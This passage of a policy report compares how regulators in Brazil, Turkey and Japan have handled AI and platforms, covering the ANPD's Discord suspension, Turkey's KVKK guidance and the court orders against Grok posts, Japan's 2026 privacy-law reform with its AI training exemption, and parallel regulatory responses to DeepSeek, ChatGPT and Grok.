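The first major test of the agency's new role was its inquiry into the group chat service Discord. The ANPD opened the inquiry after a teenager's death, according to Brasil de Fato's *Agência de Proteção de Dados investiga plataforma Discord após morte de adolescente* (2026). On 7 August 2026 it asked Discord for information, and it agreed to accept answers until 14 August. But on 12 August it ordered Discord to switch off live streaming and video sharing in Brazil within three working days. Discord could restore live video only with the agency's permission, according to Correio do Povo's *ANPD determina que Discord suspenda transmissões ao vivo no Brasil*.

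The ANPD had found faults in Discord's automated safety system during an incident involving a teenage girl, and concluded that the company could not adequately detect and interrupt situations that put minors at risk. Judging whether an automated system worked was much closer to AI safety governance than the agency's work in the Meta case, where it had asked how the company obtained its data and what it told people.

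Discord complied on 17 August and appealed, according to Maffi's *Discord recorre da suspensão de lives pela ANPD* (2026). It disputed the facts as well as the law. The agency said that the girl had streamed to more than 200 users. Discord counted 51 accounts passing through the server over about two hours, not all at the same time, and said that the server was private and invitation-only. It argued that one incident could not prove that its whole safety system was defective.

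Discord also argued that only a court may suspend a company's activities, and that a decision of this size should at least have gone to the ANPD's board, which had decided the Meta case. Discord offered a compliance plan with targets, deadlines and regular reports, much like the arrangement that ended Meta's suspension.

The wider objection is that ECA Digital requires platforms to take "reasonable measures" without defining them. Prensa Mercosur's *A ANPD, o Discord e o desafio de regular sem normas* (2026) argues that the agency needs to know what is reasonable before demanding it. Otherwise a platform learns the standard only when the agency punishes it for falling short. *O caso Discord e o teatro de segurança da ANPD* (Haikal and Becker, 2026) calls the case security theatre and questions the agency's competence, the proportionality of the suspension and its effects on competition.

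In the agency's defence, experts who spoke to the newspaper Folha agreed that it has the authority to supervise Discord, though they thought the order was open to challenge (Moraes, 2026, *ANPD tem poder para fiscalizar Discord, mas competências ainda são discutíveis*). Safety laws also often use broad standards, because a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date and would suit some services badly. A video platform and a chatbot need different protections, and each company knows its own product best. A regulator can also recognise a serious failure before it has defined every acceptable precaution.

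Others have criticised the ANPD for acting too slowly. It later created a page for complaints about social networks and apps (Correio do Povo, *Após críticas, ANPD cria página para receber denúncias contra redes sociais*). Pablo Ortellado, a public policy professor at the University of São Paulo, considered the Discord decision important but thought it too early to judge the agency's new role (Dall'Agnol, 2026, *‘Xerife das redes’, ANPD estreia novo marco de regulação das plataformas*).

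The reply is convincing for the first days of an emergency. If the agency believed that another child might soon come to harm, it had good reason not to wait two more days for Discord's answers. The reply is less convincing for a long suspension. In 2024 the ANPD could point Meta to its published guidance on legitimate interests and cookies, so Meta could see what it had to fix. Discord needs equally specific requirements, such as how quickly its system must detect a dangerous stream and how often it may fail. The agency must approve the return of live video, so it will have to decide what is sufficient for Discord. If it publishes those requirements, other platforms can meet them before a child is harmed.

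## What has Turkey's authority done about AI, and who orders the bans there?

Turkey's data protection authority, the KVKK, has published at least six documents about AI since 2021, but there appears to be no public record of it fining an AI developer or suspending an AI product. Privacy regulators in South Korea and Brazil, by contrast, got AI companies to change or withdraw services. In Turkey, criminal courts and the telecoms regulator have imposed the restrictions on AI, most prominently in July 2025, when a court blocked posts in which X's chatbot Grok insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

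### Guidance since 2021

The KVKK issued its first recommendations on AI on 15 September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It addressed them to developers, manufacturers, service providers and decision-makers (Kaledelen, Engin and Alkan, 2021, *Yapay Zekâ Alanında Kişisel Verilerin Korunmasına İlişkin Tavsiyeler Yayımlandı*). The recommendations cover fairness, accountability, users' rights and data minimisation (using no more personal data than necessary). The authority updated them in April 2025, according to Chambers.

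On 8 November 2024 the KVKK published a note on how chatbots collect and store data, which Mondaq's *The Implications of Chatbots on Personal Data* summarises. In February 2025 it advised the public to keep names, addresses, phone numbers and identity details out of their prompts (EY's *Yapay Zekâ* (2025)). Its longest publication on AI is the guide of 24 November 2025, which answers 15 questions about generative AI. In March 2026 it published two more documents, one on generative AI at work and one on AI agents. The document on agents came out about nine months before South Korea's PIPC was due to publish its own handbook.

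None of this is binding. In the November guide the KVKK interprets Law No. 6698 and creates no new duties.

### Who is responsible for a chatbot

Suppose Pelican, the hypothetical Toronto start-up, trains a model. A software firm in Istanbul builds it into a booking assistant, which a dental clinic uses to talk to patients. Turkish law distinguishes the controller from the processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions. The three companies might try to assign these roles by contract.

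To identify the controller, the KVKK looks at who actually decides what kinds of data to use, where to get them and what the outputs are for, whatever the contract says, according to KST LAW's *Navigating Generative Artificial Intelligence And Personal Data Protection In Türkiye* (2026). By that test, Pelican is probably the controller for the training, and the clinic for its patients' conversations. The Istanbul firm is a processor while it only follows the clinic's instructions, but it becomes a controller too if it starts keeping the conversations to improve its own product.

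Closed models make this harder because the clinic cannot see what data Pelican used for training. The KVKK wants companies to consider how much information the clinic can get and how much control Pelican keeps. That should shift responsibility towards Pelican, which is sensible because the clinic cannot correct data it cannot see. But the clinic is still easier to fine because it is in Turkey, while Pelican is based abroad.

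### Consent as a last resort

A running chatbot uses data in several ways, and the KVKK thinks each may need its own legal basis. Gen Temizer's *Turkish DPA Publishes Guideline On Generative Artificial Intelligence And Personal Data Protection* (2025) lists four:

- using a prompt to answer the user;
- using prompts to improve the model;
- using outputs to personalise the service;
- using outputs to improve the model.

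Pelican's contract with a user could plausibly cover answering her question, but it is much harder to argue that Pelican needs to train its next model on the question to perform that contract.

The legal basis for training is usually either explicit consent or legitimate interests, and the KVKK is wary of consent. Companies should ask for consent only if no other ground is available, according to Bener Law Office's *Guide On Generative Artificial Intelligence And The Protection Of Personal Data* (2025). *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data Protection Guidelines*, by Gürkaynak, Yıldız Özgökçen and colleagues, reports that the authority doubts consent to training can often be informed and free, because the systems are so large and their later uses so unpredictable. If the consent turns out to be invalid, everything the company did based on it may be unlawful, and by then the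 data may be embedded in the model's parameters. A company that scrapes the web is therefore left mainly with legitimate interests.

### What the KVKK added to the law

Much of the guide restates Law No. 6698. The table separates the existing rules from the KVKK's additions. It draws on accounts by Gen Temizer and Bener Law Office, and on Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *Generative Artificial Intelligence And Personal Data Protection Guide Published* (2025).

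| Topic | Already in Law No. 6698 | What the KVKK added |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Must be specific, explicit and legitimate (Article 4) | "To develop our database" is too vague; each stage of a model's life needs its own purpose |
| Legal basis | One of the listed grounds (Articles 5 and 6) | A separate ground for each use of prompts and outputs |
| Transfers abroad | Adequacy decision, safeguards or limited exceptions (Article 9) | Little beyond confirming that the rules cover training, storage and cloud services |
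| Information | Notice to the people concerned (Article 10) | Tell users they are talking to an AI; publish a notice about scraping if contacting people is impossible |
| Automated decisions | Objection to a harmful result (Article 11) | People should be able to challenge the reasons as well as the result |
| Security | Technical and organisational measures (Article 12) | Impact assessments, checks against prompt injection, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find weaknesses |

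The transfer rules matter most to Turkish companies that use foreign chatbots. If the dental clinic sends patients' questions to Pelican's servers in the United States, it needs a lawful way to transfer them.

During training, people also keep their rights to see, correct and erase their data. The KVKK acknowledges that these rights are hard to exercise against a model, and wants companies to label or map their data so they can find a person's records. It asks companies to collect children's data only when strictly necessary and to design services for the child's age, according to Chambers. It also suggests measures for parents (Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Agency released Generative Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data Protection* (2025)).

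The KVKK's most far-reaching interpretation is that the law applies to personal data in a chatbot's output, even if the user entered none. A request to Pelican's chatbot for the best dentists in Izmir contains no personal data, for example, but the answer may. The authority also recommends monitoring and filtering personal data in outputs for accuracy. If the chatbot invents a malpractice case against one of the dentists, that is a data protection problem even if the training data never mentioned her.

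### Advice beyond personal data

The November guide also covers dangers that need not involve personal data, including invented facts, copyright infringement and biased answers. *Guide on Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Protection of Personal Data Published* (Mutlu, 2025) highlights human checking of outputs, among other points. The KVKK treats bias as a question of fairness under Article 4 of the existing law. It also advises caution about using generative AI in decisions such as hiring or lending if a company cannot predict or manage the risk of an unfair result.

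The workplace document, *İş Yerlerinde Üretken Yapay Zekâ Araçlarının Kullanımı* (2026), goes much further beyond privacy. The KVKK lists six risks of "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without their employer's knowledge or approval. Only one is about personal data. The others are untraceable decisions, wrong or biased output, leaked trade secrets, damage to reputation and weaker cybersecurity.

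The KVKK considers an outright ban unrealistic because it would encourage employees to use the tools in secret. It suggests a written policy instead, which might allow staff to polish a text with a public chatbot but not to upload customer files. The authority also warns of automation bias, or accepting a machine's answer without questioning it, and wants people to use AI output to support a decision, never as its basis. In the document on agents, it asks for human oversight in proportion to the system's autonomy and for records that let people trace how agents interact, according to Chambers.

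This is reasonable safety advice, but the KVKK can enforce it only where personal data are involved. If an employee pastes patient records into a chatbot, the employer, as data controller, may be liable for the breach. The KVKK also advises users to check a chatbot's output, but it cannot punish an engineer under Law No. 6698 for copying a wrong load limit for a bridge, because the load limit is not personal data.

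### Two investigations and no decision

On 11 February 2026 the KVKK opened investigations into two AI products on its own initiative. One concerns X and xAI, the developer of Grok. The authority suspects they developed and released Grok without legally required safeguards and may have processed personal data unlawfully, according to Pi Legal Consultancy's *Turkish Data Protection Authority Launches Ex Officio Investigation Into Grok AI* (2026). Chambers links the case to deepfakes. The other investigation concerns Google Assistant and recordings users had not intended to make.

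Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Authority opened an ex officio investigation into X* (2026) still listed the Grok case as under deliberation in early December 2026. In May, Chambers found that Turkey had not yet developed any AI-specific enforcement practice. The law firm Erdem & Erdem's list of data protection news, published alongside Mutlu's article, includes KVKK decisions and announcements up to the end of October on loyalty cards, security cameras and biometric attendance checks, but no decision against an AI developer. The KVKK could have made such a decision without publishing it, since the list reports in August 2026 on a fine decided in May 2024.

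The authority's ordinary fines are unlikely to deter a large AI developer. In September 2026, Anadolu Ajansı's *KVKK'den müşterilerinin kişisel bilgilerini koruyamayan şirkete 1 milyon lira ceza* reported that the authority had fined a restaurant company 1 million lira, or about 2 lira per affected customer, after attackers accessed the data of 505,337 customers.

The KVKK is therefore hard to call a de facto AI regulator at present. It has set expectations, which Gürkaynak and colleagues advise companies to read as a clear sign of its enforcement priorities. But although it has the power to halt unlawful processing, it has not publicly used that power against an AI product, and the courts restricted Grok's output before the KVKK opened its own case. Another body, Turkey's Advertisement Board, issued the fines for misleading claims about AI. A suspension or a large fine in the Grok case would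 change this assessment considerably. The KVKK's president, Faruk Bilir, said in late November 2026 that Turkey needs a law specific to AI, according to Haberler's *KVKK Başkanı Bilir, Türkiye'de yapay zekaya özgü kanun gerektiğini söyledi* (2026).

### The court order against Grok

In July 2025, after an update that reportedly relaxed its safety filters, Grok gave users vulgar replies about Erdoğan, the Prophet Muhammad and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The Ankara chief public prosecutor opened an investigation and asked a criminal court to block access, according to bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*. The city's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace granted the request on 9 July (Global Voices, *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok*, 2025). The telecoms regulator, the Information and Communication Technologies Authority (BTK),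 then carried out the order.

The order covered only about 50 posts and Grok stayed available, though some headlines called it a ban on the chatbot. The responsible minister said Turkey would block Grok entirely if necessary, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The authorities relied on laws that make such insults a crime punishable by up to four years in prison. Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul Bilgi University, said the order was meant to "protect public order".

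Data protection law would have suited most of this poorly. Personal data are about living people, and Atatürk died in 1938. Religious values do not belong to any identifiable person. Erdoğan could in theory have complained about inaccurate data, but the prosecutor objected that the posts were insulting, which does not depend on how Grok obtained or used information about him. The prosecutor also wanted particular posts removed quickly, and Turkey already had a well-used procedure for that. Under its Internet Law (No. 5651), a judge can order content removed or blocked to protect public order or national security, and in urgent cases an administrative authority can do so.

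The order blocked replies that Grok had already written and left it to xAI to prevent new ones. The company said it had taken action against hate speech.

In September 2025 another court order banned access to Grok's whole X account under Article 8/A of the Internet Law, again for national security and public order (bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*). Nobody has enforced it, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*. Internet providers generally cannot block one account on an encrypted site without blocking the whole site, so enforcing such an order depends on X's cooperation.

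According to the same article, the monitoring group Expression Interrupted found 12 other blocked Grok posts in four cases between February 2025 and August 2026. If the February date is right, the July order was not the first against Grok's posts, although Reuters and others reported that it was. The 12 posts dealt with allegations against officials and people close to them, such as a claim that a deputy minister's relative got a civil service job without the required exam. Blocking them had no obvious benefit for national security or AI safety, and it made it harder for people in Turkey to read about alleged favouritism. The courts' willingness to act against Grok is therefore weak evidence that Turkey supervises AI well.

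A law signed on 30 April 2026 widened BTK's powers over social networks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Law on Amendments to the Social Services Law* (2026). It also bars social networks from serving children under 15. Platforms with more than 10 million daily users in Turkey must obey certain urgent removal or blocking orders within an hour (JURIST, *Türkiye lawmakers approve bill restricting social media access for children under 15*, 2026). The law expanded the role of Turkey's telecoms regulator, unlike Brazil's legislation on children's safety online, which expanded that of its privacy agency.

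### A fine for every AI-generated post

A draft amendment to Law No. 6698, which reached parliament on 9 January 2026, would give the KVKK a much larger role. A social network or other digital platform that lets people share AI-generated audio, images or text without the consent of the person concerned would be fined 5% of its previous year's turnover. CMS's *Türkiye proposes amendment to data protection law introducing platform liability* explains that the fine would apply separately to each item and that the platform would pay it, not the person who posted the item.

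A platform with a turnover of 10 billion lira would owe 500 million lira for one deepfake, about 29 times the KVKK's current maximum fine. Twenty deepfakes would cost it a full year's turnover. Waiting for complaints would be too risky, so the platform would have to check material before publication or remove anything that looked AI-generated.

The draft's sponsors say it protects personal data and privacy without restricting free expression. That is easy to accept for a fake nude image but harder for political content, because a politician is unlikely to consent to an AI-written summary of allegations against him, and CMS mentions no exception for news, satire or accurate statements. Read literally, the draft could make the KVKK responsible for the kind of Grok post that courts now block on national security grounds. It would do little about the model itself, because the fine is for allowing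 people to share the content.

A separate bill of 5 December 2025 would require people to label AI-generated content, with criminal penalties if they do not. Chambers listed both bills as under review in May 2026. Erdem & Erdem's list of legal changes, which runs to the end of October, does not show that parliament has passed the amendment to Law No. 6698.

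## How has Japan's commission handled AI?

In June 2023 Japan's PPC told OpenAI what to keep out of ChatGPT's training data. There appears to be no public record of the commission taking stronger action against any AI developer since then. Its main work on AI has been a reform of Japan's privacy law, the APPI, that will let companies train AI on some personal data, including medical records, without the consent of the people concerned. Parliament passed the reform in July 2026, but most of it is not yet in force.

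### The notice to OpenAI

The PPC sent its notice to two OpenAI companies on 1 June 2023, two months after Italy's order had taken ChatGPT offline there. The PPC (2023) published a summary the next day in *生成AIサービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について*. Its main concern was sensitive data, such as medical histories, criminal records and beliefs. OpenAI was not to collect such data about anyone without consent unless one of the APPI's exceptions applied. When gathering training material, it was to:

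- take steps to keep sensitive data out of what it collected;
- reduce whatever got in anyway, as soon as possible;
- delete or de-identify any that it still found, before turning the material into a training dataset;
- stop collecting sensitive data from a particular website or supplier if the person concerned or the PPC asked, unless it had a good reason to refuse.

The commission also told OpenAI not to handle sensitive data in the prompts of users who had opted out of training, and to tell users and non-users, in Japanese, what it used personal data for.

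The four steps are realistic about scraping, because the PPC asked for effort at each stage and did not demand a perfectly clean dataset.

The PPC's notice to OpenAI rested on Article 147 of the APPI, which covers guidance and advice. *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (Policy Research Institute, 2023), a law firm newsletter, describes it as the first such guidance to a generative AI platform. The published summary contains no deadline, penalty or finding that OpenAI had broken the law. The PPC said only that it might do more if it found new causes for concern. *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny* (Sakamaki, 2023) calls the PPC the second regulator in the world to act against OpenAI, but describes the guidance as "only a slap on the hand".

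The PPC also warned businesses that typing customers' data into a chatbot without their consent may break the law if the provider uses the data for anything except answering the prompt. It told them to check that the provider would not train on what they entered, and gave public bodies similar advice. It warned ordinary users that a chatbot might repeat their details to others, accurately or not. These warnings may have had more practical effect than the notice, because a Japanese company is much easier for the PPC to investigate than OpenAI.

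### Where the PPC has used its powers

The PPC's formal enforcement has concentrated on brokers of name lists rather than AI companies. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it gave private organisations guidance or advice 455 times but issued only two recommendations and one order, according to *個人情報保護委員会「令和７年度年次報告」のご報告* (Watanabe and Koshida, 2026), a law firm's summary of the commission's annual report. All three measures were against two brokers that had supplied personal details despite knowing that the details might reach fraud gangs. The PPC issued no recommendations in the first three months of 2026, according to MLex's *Japan's privacy commission issues more supervisory guidance in 1Q* (2026).

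An AI developer could still be among the 455. The PPC usually names companies that receive a recommendation, but names those that receive guidance only in some cases, such as when a service is widely used and the risk to people is high. Its public notice about DeepSeek was not a formal measure against the company.

The annual report includes a case about a website that collected the names of reported sex offenders from news articles and put them on a map. The PPC told the site's operator that this broke the rules on improper use and on passing data to others, even though newspapers had already published the names. The case matters to anyone who scrapes the web.

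The law made the PPC's strongest powers hard to use, so the commission has rarely used them. It could normally issue an order only if a company had ignored a recommendation without good reason and a serious violation of someone's rights was imminent. Katsuya Uga, a leading scholar of administrative law, told BUSINESS LAWYERS (2026), in *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正*, that the commission had issued only one emergency order (an order without a prior recommendation) in about 20 years. It issued that order in May 2025 against one of the two list brokers.

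### A hospital's records under the present law

The APPI requires consent, with exceptions, to use personal data for a new purpose (Article 18), collect sensitive data (Article 20) or share data with third parties (Article 27). Most disputes about AI training concern these three rules.

Suppose two hospitals in Osaka belong to the same group but are separate legal entities. A software company wants their patients' records to train a model that finds early signs of kidney disease. Whether the patients must consent depends on who will use the records and for whom.

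| Arrangement | Is consent needed now? | After the reform takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital trains a model on its own records | Not if its stated purpose covers the training | No change |
| The hospital pays the company to train a model for the hospital | No, because the company is only a contractor | No, but the law will directly forbid the company to use the records for itself |
| The hospital gives the records to the company for the company's own model | Yes | Not if both meet the conditions of the new exemption |
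| The two hospitals pool their records to train a shared model | Usually yes | Not if both meet the conditions |

Most AI companies want the third arrangement because they can sell the resulting model to other hospitals. At present it would mean contacting thousands of patients, some of whom have moved or died.

The hospitals might avoid the need for consent by relying on an exception for academic research, or on one for public health that applies when consent is difficult to obtain. A separate medical data law also lets certified businesses handle patients' data. But an uncertified software company building a commercial product would probably need consent.

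### The new exemption

The cabinet sent the reform bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, on 7 April 2026. The lower house passed it on 26 May and the upper house on 10 July. The government promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026, according to Watanabe's detailed account of the final text, *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (2026). PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) gives the same dates. Some of the penalty provisions take effect on 17 January 2027. The cabinet must choose a starting date for the main part, including the AI exemption, no later than 16 July 2028. Until the exemption takes effect, the hospitals need the consent shown in the middle column.

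The exemption covers what the Act calls "the creation of statistics, etc.", and the government has confirmed that this can include developing AI. The activity must meet five tests:

1. It uses a large amount of information.
2. It extracts, classifies, compares or otherwise analyses parts of that information.
3. It produces information about trends or characteristics of the whole.
4. The result is not information about an individual.
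5. The PPC's rules list it as an activity unlikely to harm people's rights.

The fourth test matters most. In Watanabe's reading, training a language model on general patterns in a mass of text can qualify, but a tool that scores individual job applicants generally cannot. Fine-tuning a model on one person's habits may also fail to qualify.

The kidney model is harder to classify. It learns general patterns from thousands of records, which fits the exemption, but a hospital buys it to assess individual patients. Watanabe says that an AI system that estimates a person's health risk and shows them the result needs careful examination. Under a sensible reading, the exemption would cover training the model but not each later diagnosis, which would be an ordinary use of that patient's data. The PPC will have to clarify in its rules whether this reading is correct.

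To share records under the exemption, a hospital and the company must make a written agreement that cites the exemption, and publish their names and a description of the project. The company must use the records only for that project and keep its published notice up to date as long as it holds them. It generally may not pass the records on, and it can never use the exemption to do so. A foreign company can also receive the records if it maintains safeguards that meet Japanese standards.

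A hospital will not always have to remove patients' names before handing over records. The government told the Diet that always requiring this would be too heavy a burden because many medical records are free text, but that a hospital would break the law if it handed over names that were clearly unnecessary and easy to delete. Doctors have a separate duty of confidentiality. The health ministry said that following the APPI's conditions would count in a doctor's favour but would not be decisive, so a hospital could satisfy the PPC and still have to justify the disclosure under medical law.

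The exemption will also let developers scrape sensitive data from the web without consent if the data are already public and the developers announce what they are doing. This removes much of the legal basis for the first demand in the 2023 notice. If the exemption had been in force then, OpenAI could have collected a published interview in which someone discussed her cancer, as long as it made the required announcement and used the interview only for qualifying training. The government has said that the PPC's rules and guidelines will still encourage developers to delete or disguise sensitive data before training, so part of the 2023 notice may remain as guidance.

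The reform is stricter in one respect for suppliers of AI services. A firm that processes data for a client must not use the data beyond what the client's job requires. Watanabe's example of a forbidden use is training a general-purpose model on clients' data. A cloud chatbot provider that wants to learn from a client's conversations will therefore need another legal route.

### Surcharges based on profit

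The reform also gives the PPC its first power to impose financial surcharges. Until now, a company could stop when ordered to and keep what it had earned. The new surcharge equals the money or other financial benefit that the company gained from the violation. It applies only if all of the following are true:

- the company supplied or used data in ways likely to help someone act illegally or discriminate unfairly, obtained data by deception, passed data to others without the required consent, or broke the terms of the new exemption;
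- it did not take proper care to prevent the violation;
- more than 1,000 people were affected;
- the harm to people's rights was not minor.

If the software company receives records of 5,000 patients to train its kidney model and sells those records to a marketing firm for ¥20 million, the PPC could take the ¥20 million. But if the company secretly uses the records to build individual risk scores and has not yet sold any scores, there may be little or nothing to take. Linking a later profit to one dataset among many will also be difficult. South Korea's penalties are a percentage of revenue, so they do not depend on proving what a company gained from the violation.

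The government said an organisation might not have taken proper care if it simply believed a recipient's description of its project. A hospital that is paid for its records should therefore examine the company's plans and keep evidence that it did.

Poor security is not on the list, so a company that carelessly leaks a million records pays no surcharge. The government called this a "small start" and promised to reconsider the scope when it reviews the law after three years. Uga praised the new powers as a first step towards effective enforcement. He was more impressed by the lower threshold for orders than by the surcharge, and thought the PPC should not normally have to issue a recommendation before an order.

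The PPC will also be able to ask cloud companies and other intermediaries to help stop a violation. This could matter when a foreign AI developer ignores the commission but rents servers from a company that does business in Japan. The PPC will only be able to make a request, though, and Uga would have preferred a power to order intermediaries to help.

### Children and faces

For anyone under 16, a parent or other legal representative will normally give consent and receive notices, a higher age than South Korea's 14 or Brazil's 12. With some exceptions, the child or representative can also demand that a company stop using the child's data, even if the company has done nothing illegal.

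A separate duty requires companies to prioritize a minor's best interests. Watanabe thinks it could guide how the law treats addictive design and biased recommendation systems. It might therefore let the PPC challenge a companion chatbot that uses a child's conversations to keep her talking, although the duty is much less specific than Brazil's online safety law for children.

A chatbot provider cannot apply the age limit without knowing its users' ages, but if it asks everybody for an identity card, it collects more personal data than it otherwise needs. Members of the Diet pointed out that an abusive parent could consent on a child's behalf. The government replied that the parent keeps that power unless a court has removed or suspended parental authority.

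The biometric rules mainly cover facial recognition. A shop that uses it to identify customers will have to say who runs the system, why, and how to object. A sign that says "facial recognition in use" will not be enough. Customers can ask the shop to stop using their facial data without proving that it broke the law. The shop also cannot sell the data under the opt-out rules that list brokers use to share information. A camera that only counts visitors is outside these rules.

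A customer who objects may first have to provide another image of her face so that the shop can find the record to delete. The government said the shop could use that image only for the deletion.

### Competitiveness and control

The government's case for the exemption is largely economic. Minister Hisashi Matsumoto called the existing rules an obstacle to adopting AI, according to apd.cat's *Japan will allow using personal data without consent for AI* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya, yapay zekayı desteklemek için kişisel verilerin kullanılabilmesini sağlayan yasayı kabul etti*, citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reports that the exemption is meant to make Japan more competitive in AI.

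There is a good argument for the exemption besides competitiveness. If a project only produces general findings, patients may get better medicine and lose very little, while asking everyone for consent could leave out the people who are hardest to reach and make the model less accurate for them. The competitiveness argument is weaker because foreign developers can use the exemption too. An American company with more computing power may benefit from Japanese records as much as a start-up in Osaka.

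Opponents object to the loss of control over personal data. 郡山りょう事務所 (2026), the office of an opposition politician, warned in slides that the law's emphasis could shift towards data moving without the person's involvement. Yuasa (2026) also warned, in the business magazine Toyo Keizai, of greater risks of privacy violations and crime. In the upper house, the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and Okinawa no Kaze proposed excluding sensitive data from the exemption, but the committee rejected their amendment on 8 July.

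A company cannot use the reform to collect data for advertising or to judge individuals, so Apd.cat goes too far in calling it a model of "presumed consent". Opponents have a stronger case when they doubt that training separates the data from the people. An expert told the Diet that training a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, does not anonymise the data. Someone might recover details from the model, or work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The government answered that exempt projects must produce results even more general than anonymised data, so the risk was very low.

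That is true of a table of average blood pressures, but it is less convincing for a large AI model, since researchers have recovered names and phone numbers from language models. The government also accepted that no general technique can prove that a model retains none of someone's data, yet it decided against advance reviews or compulsory outside audits. The case for checking the riskiest projects in advance is stronger if nobody can reliably repair the damage afterwards. The government answered that the PPC could investigate later and that guidelines and agreements between the parties would prevent most problems. It also said that a developer that had taken reasonable technical precautions would not automatically break the rules if someone later identified a person.

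People who suffer harm will still have to sue for themselves. The PPC had proposed letting consumer organisations seek injunctions and compensation on their behalf, but dropped the idea from its reform policy, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (PPC, 2026). The PPC cited relations between the groups involved and the difficulty of fitting consumer lawsuits into a law about individual rights. Both houses of the Diet asked the government to keep studying the idea.

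The upper house added some protection through a resolution asking the PPC to make sensitive data a supervisory priority and to consider the risk that a model will identify people or infer sensitive facts about them. Another part of the government plans an economic security bill for 2027 that would make holders of large datasets notify the state before sharing sensitive personal data, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), citing Kyodo.

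### A regulator that loosens its own rules

Without a consent requirement, the PPC will still regulate AI by deciding which kinds of AI development qualify for the exemption, what developers must disclose and when to punish them. Those decisions may influence more AI projects than its notice to OpenAI did. The PPC will rely on developers to decide whether they qualify, and intervene if they get it wrong. South Korea's special rule on original data instead requires the privacy regulator to approve each project before it starts.

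This makes the public notices very important. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* that, under draft rules, each data-sharing deal would have its own web page that names both parties and that search engines could find. Journalists and patient groups could then list every hospital supplying an AI company. But a patient would have to know that the page existed, and a vague description such as "medical AI research" would tell her little about what will happen to her records.

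Another reason for caution is that the PPC will supervise a policy it was also responsible for promoting. The cabinet's AI plan of December 2025 assigned it the work on easing consent rules for AI development. Both houses of the Diet told the government to respect the PPC's independence when making the detailed rules.

For now, the PPC is more an adviser on AI than a de facto AI regulator. It told OpenAI early on what it expected, but it has not publicly tested whether a developer would obey an order. It may also soon operate alongside stronger AI-specific rules, since the government plans to add penalties to Japan's AI Promotion Act, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

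Staff time will partly determine whether the exemption leads to real supervision. The PPC and the bodies that work with it handled 17,139 reports of data leaks from private organisations in the year to March 2026, and the PPC received more than three-quarters of them directly. Rijo reports that leaks affecting a single person make up 84% of reports and that the draft rules may let organisations file them in batches. If that frees enough investigators, the PPC could start comparing what AI developers publish with what they do. Both houses also asked for more staff and money for the commission.

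## Do regulators facing the same AI product reach the same answer?

The regulators that responded to DeepSeek, ChatGPT and X's chatbot Grok mostly agreed about what was wrong with these products. Their responses ranged from a warning to a ban, depending on their powers and on how far the company was willing to cooperate. In the winter of 2025, for example, South Korea's PIPC got DeepSeek to withdraw its app, while Japan's PPC published a notice for the app's users.

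| Product and authority | Legal question | Finding | Remedy and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, South Korea (PIPC) | Did users know about and consent to transfers abroad? | No | Voluntary suspension, then recommendations; downloads resumed in April 2025 |
| DeepSeek, Japan (PPC) | None decided | None | Notice to users |
| DeepSeek, Italy (Garante) | Does EU law apply, and did DeepSeek follow it? | It applies; apparent breaches | Ban, still in force in January 2026 |
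| DeepSeek, Berlin | Do data flows to China meet EU transfer rules? | No | Request to Apple and Google to consider blocking the app; they left it up |
| Grok, Brazil (ANPD and two other bodies) | Did X prevent sexualised images of minors and non-consenting adults? | X's measures were insufficient | Orders in February 2026; investigations continued |
| Grok, UK (ICO) | Did X and xAI use personal data lawfully and build in safeguards? | None announced | Investigations opened in February 2026 |
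| Grok, Canada (federal commissioner) | Was there valid consent, and was the purpose appropriate? | No to both | Five recommendations, one refused; unresolved in June 2026 |
| ChatGPT, Italy (Garante) | Did OpenAI have a legal basis for training, inform people and protect children? | Breaches, in a decision that a court later annulled | Emergency order in 2023, lifted after changes |
| ChatGPT, South Korea (PIPC) | Did OpenAI report a data leak in time? | No | Fine of 3.6 million won in 2023 |
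| ChatGPT, Japan (PPC) | Might OpenAI collect sensitive data without consent? | None | Notice to OpenAI in 2023 |
| ChatGPT, Canada (four commissioners) | Did OpenAI handle personal data lawfully? | Not when it trained its early models | Commitments from OpenAI in 2026 |

### DeepSeek: a ban, a negotiation and a notice

Italy's Garante wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, three days before the PIPC did. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian stores and was not subject to EU law. The Garante found that the website still worked and that registered users still had access. On 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, as Christakis and Raj recount in *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026).

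Two weeks later DeepSeek's website and installed apps still worked in South Korea too, but the PIPC accepted this while the company changed its practices. DeepSeek's attitude to the regulator seems to explain the different outcomes better than anything in the product.

In February 2025, Japan's PPC told the public that DeepSeek stored users' data on servers in China, where it was subject to Chinese law. The PPC made no finding and ordered no change. A regulator can publish such a notice within days because it does not have to prove a violation first. However, the notice did not protect information that users had already entered into the chatbot, such as their medical histories.

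Other European authorities opened inquiries or warned the public, while Berlin's tried to have DeepSeek removed from the app stores. On 6 May 2025 it asked the company to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or make those transfers lawful. When DeepSeek did not comply, the authority reported the app to Apple and Google on 27 June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The notices were not binding, and both companies left the app in their stores.

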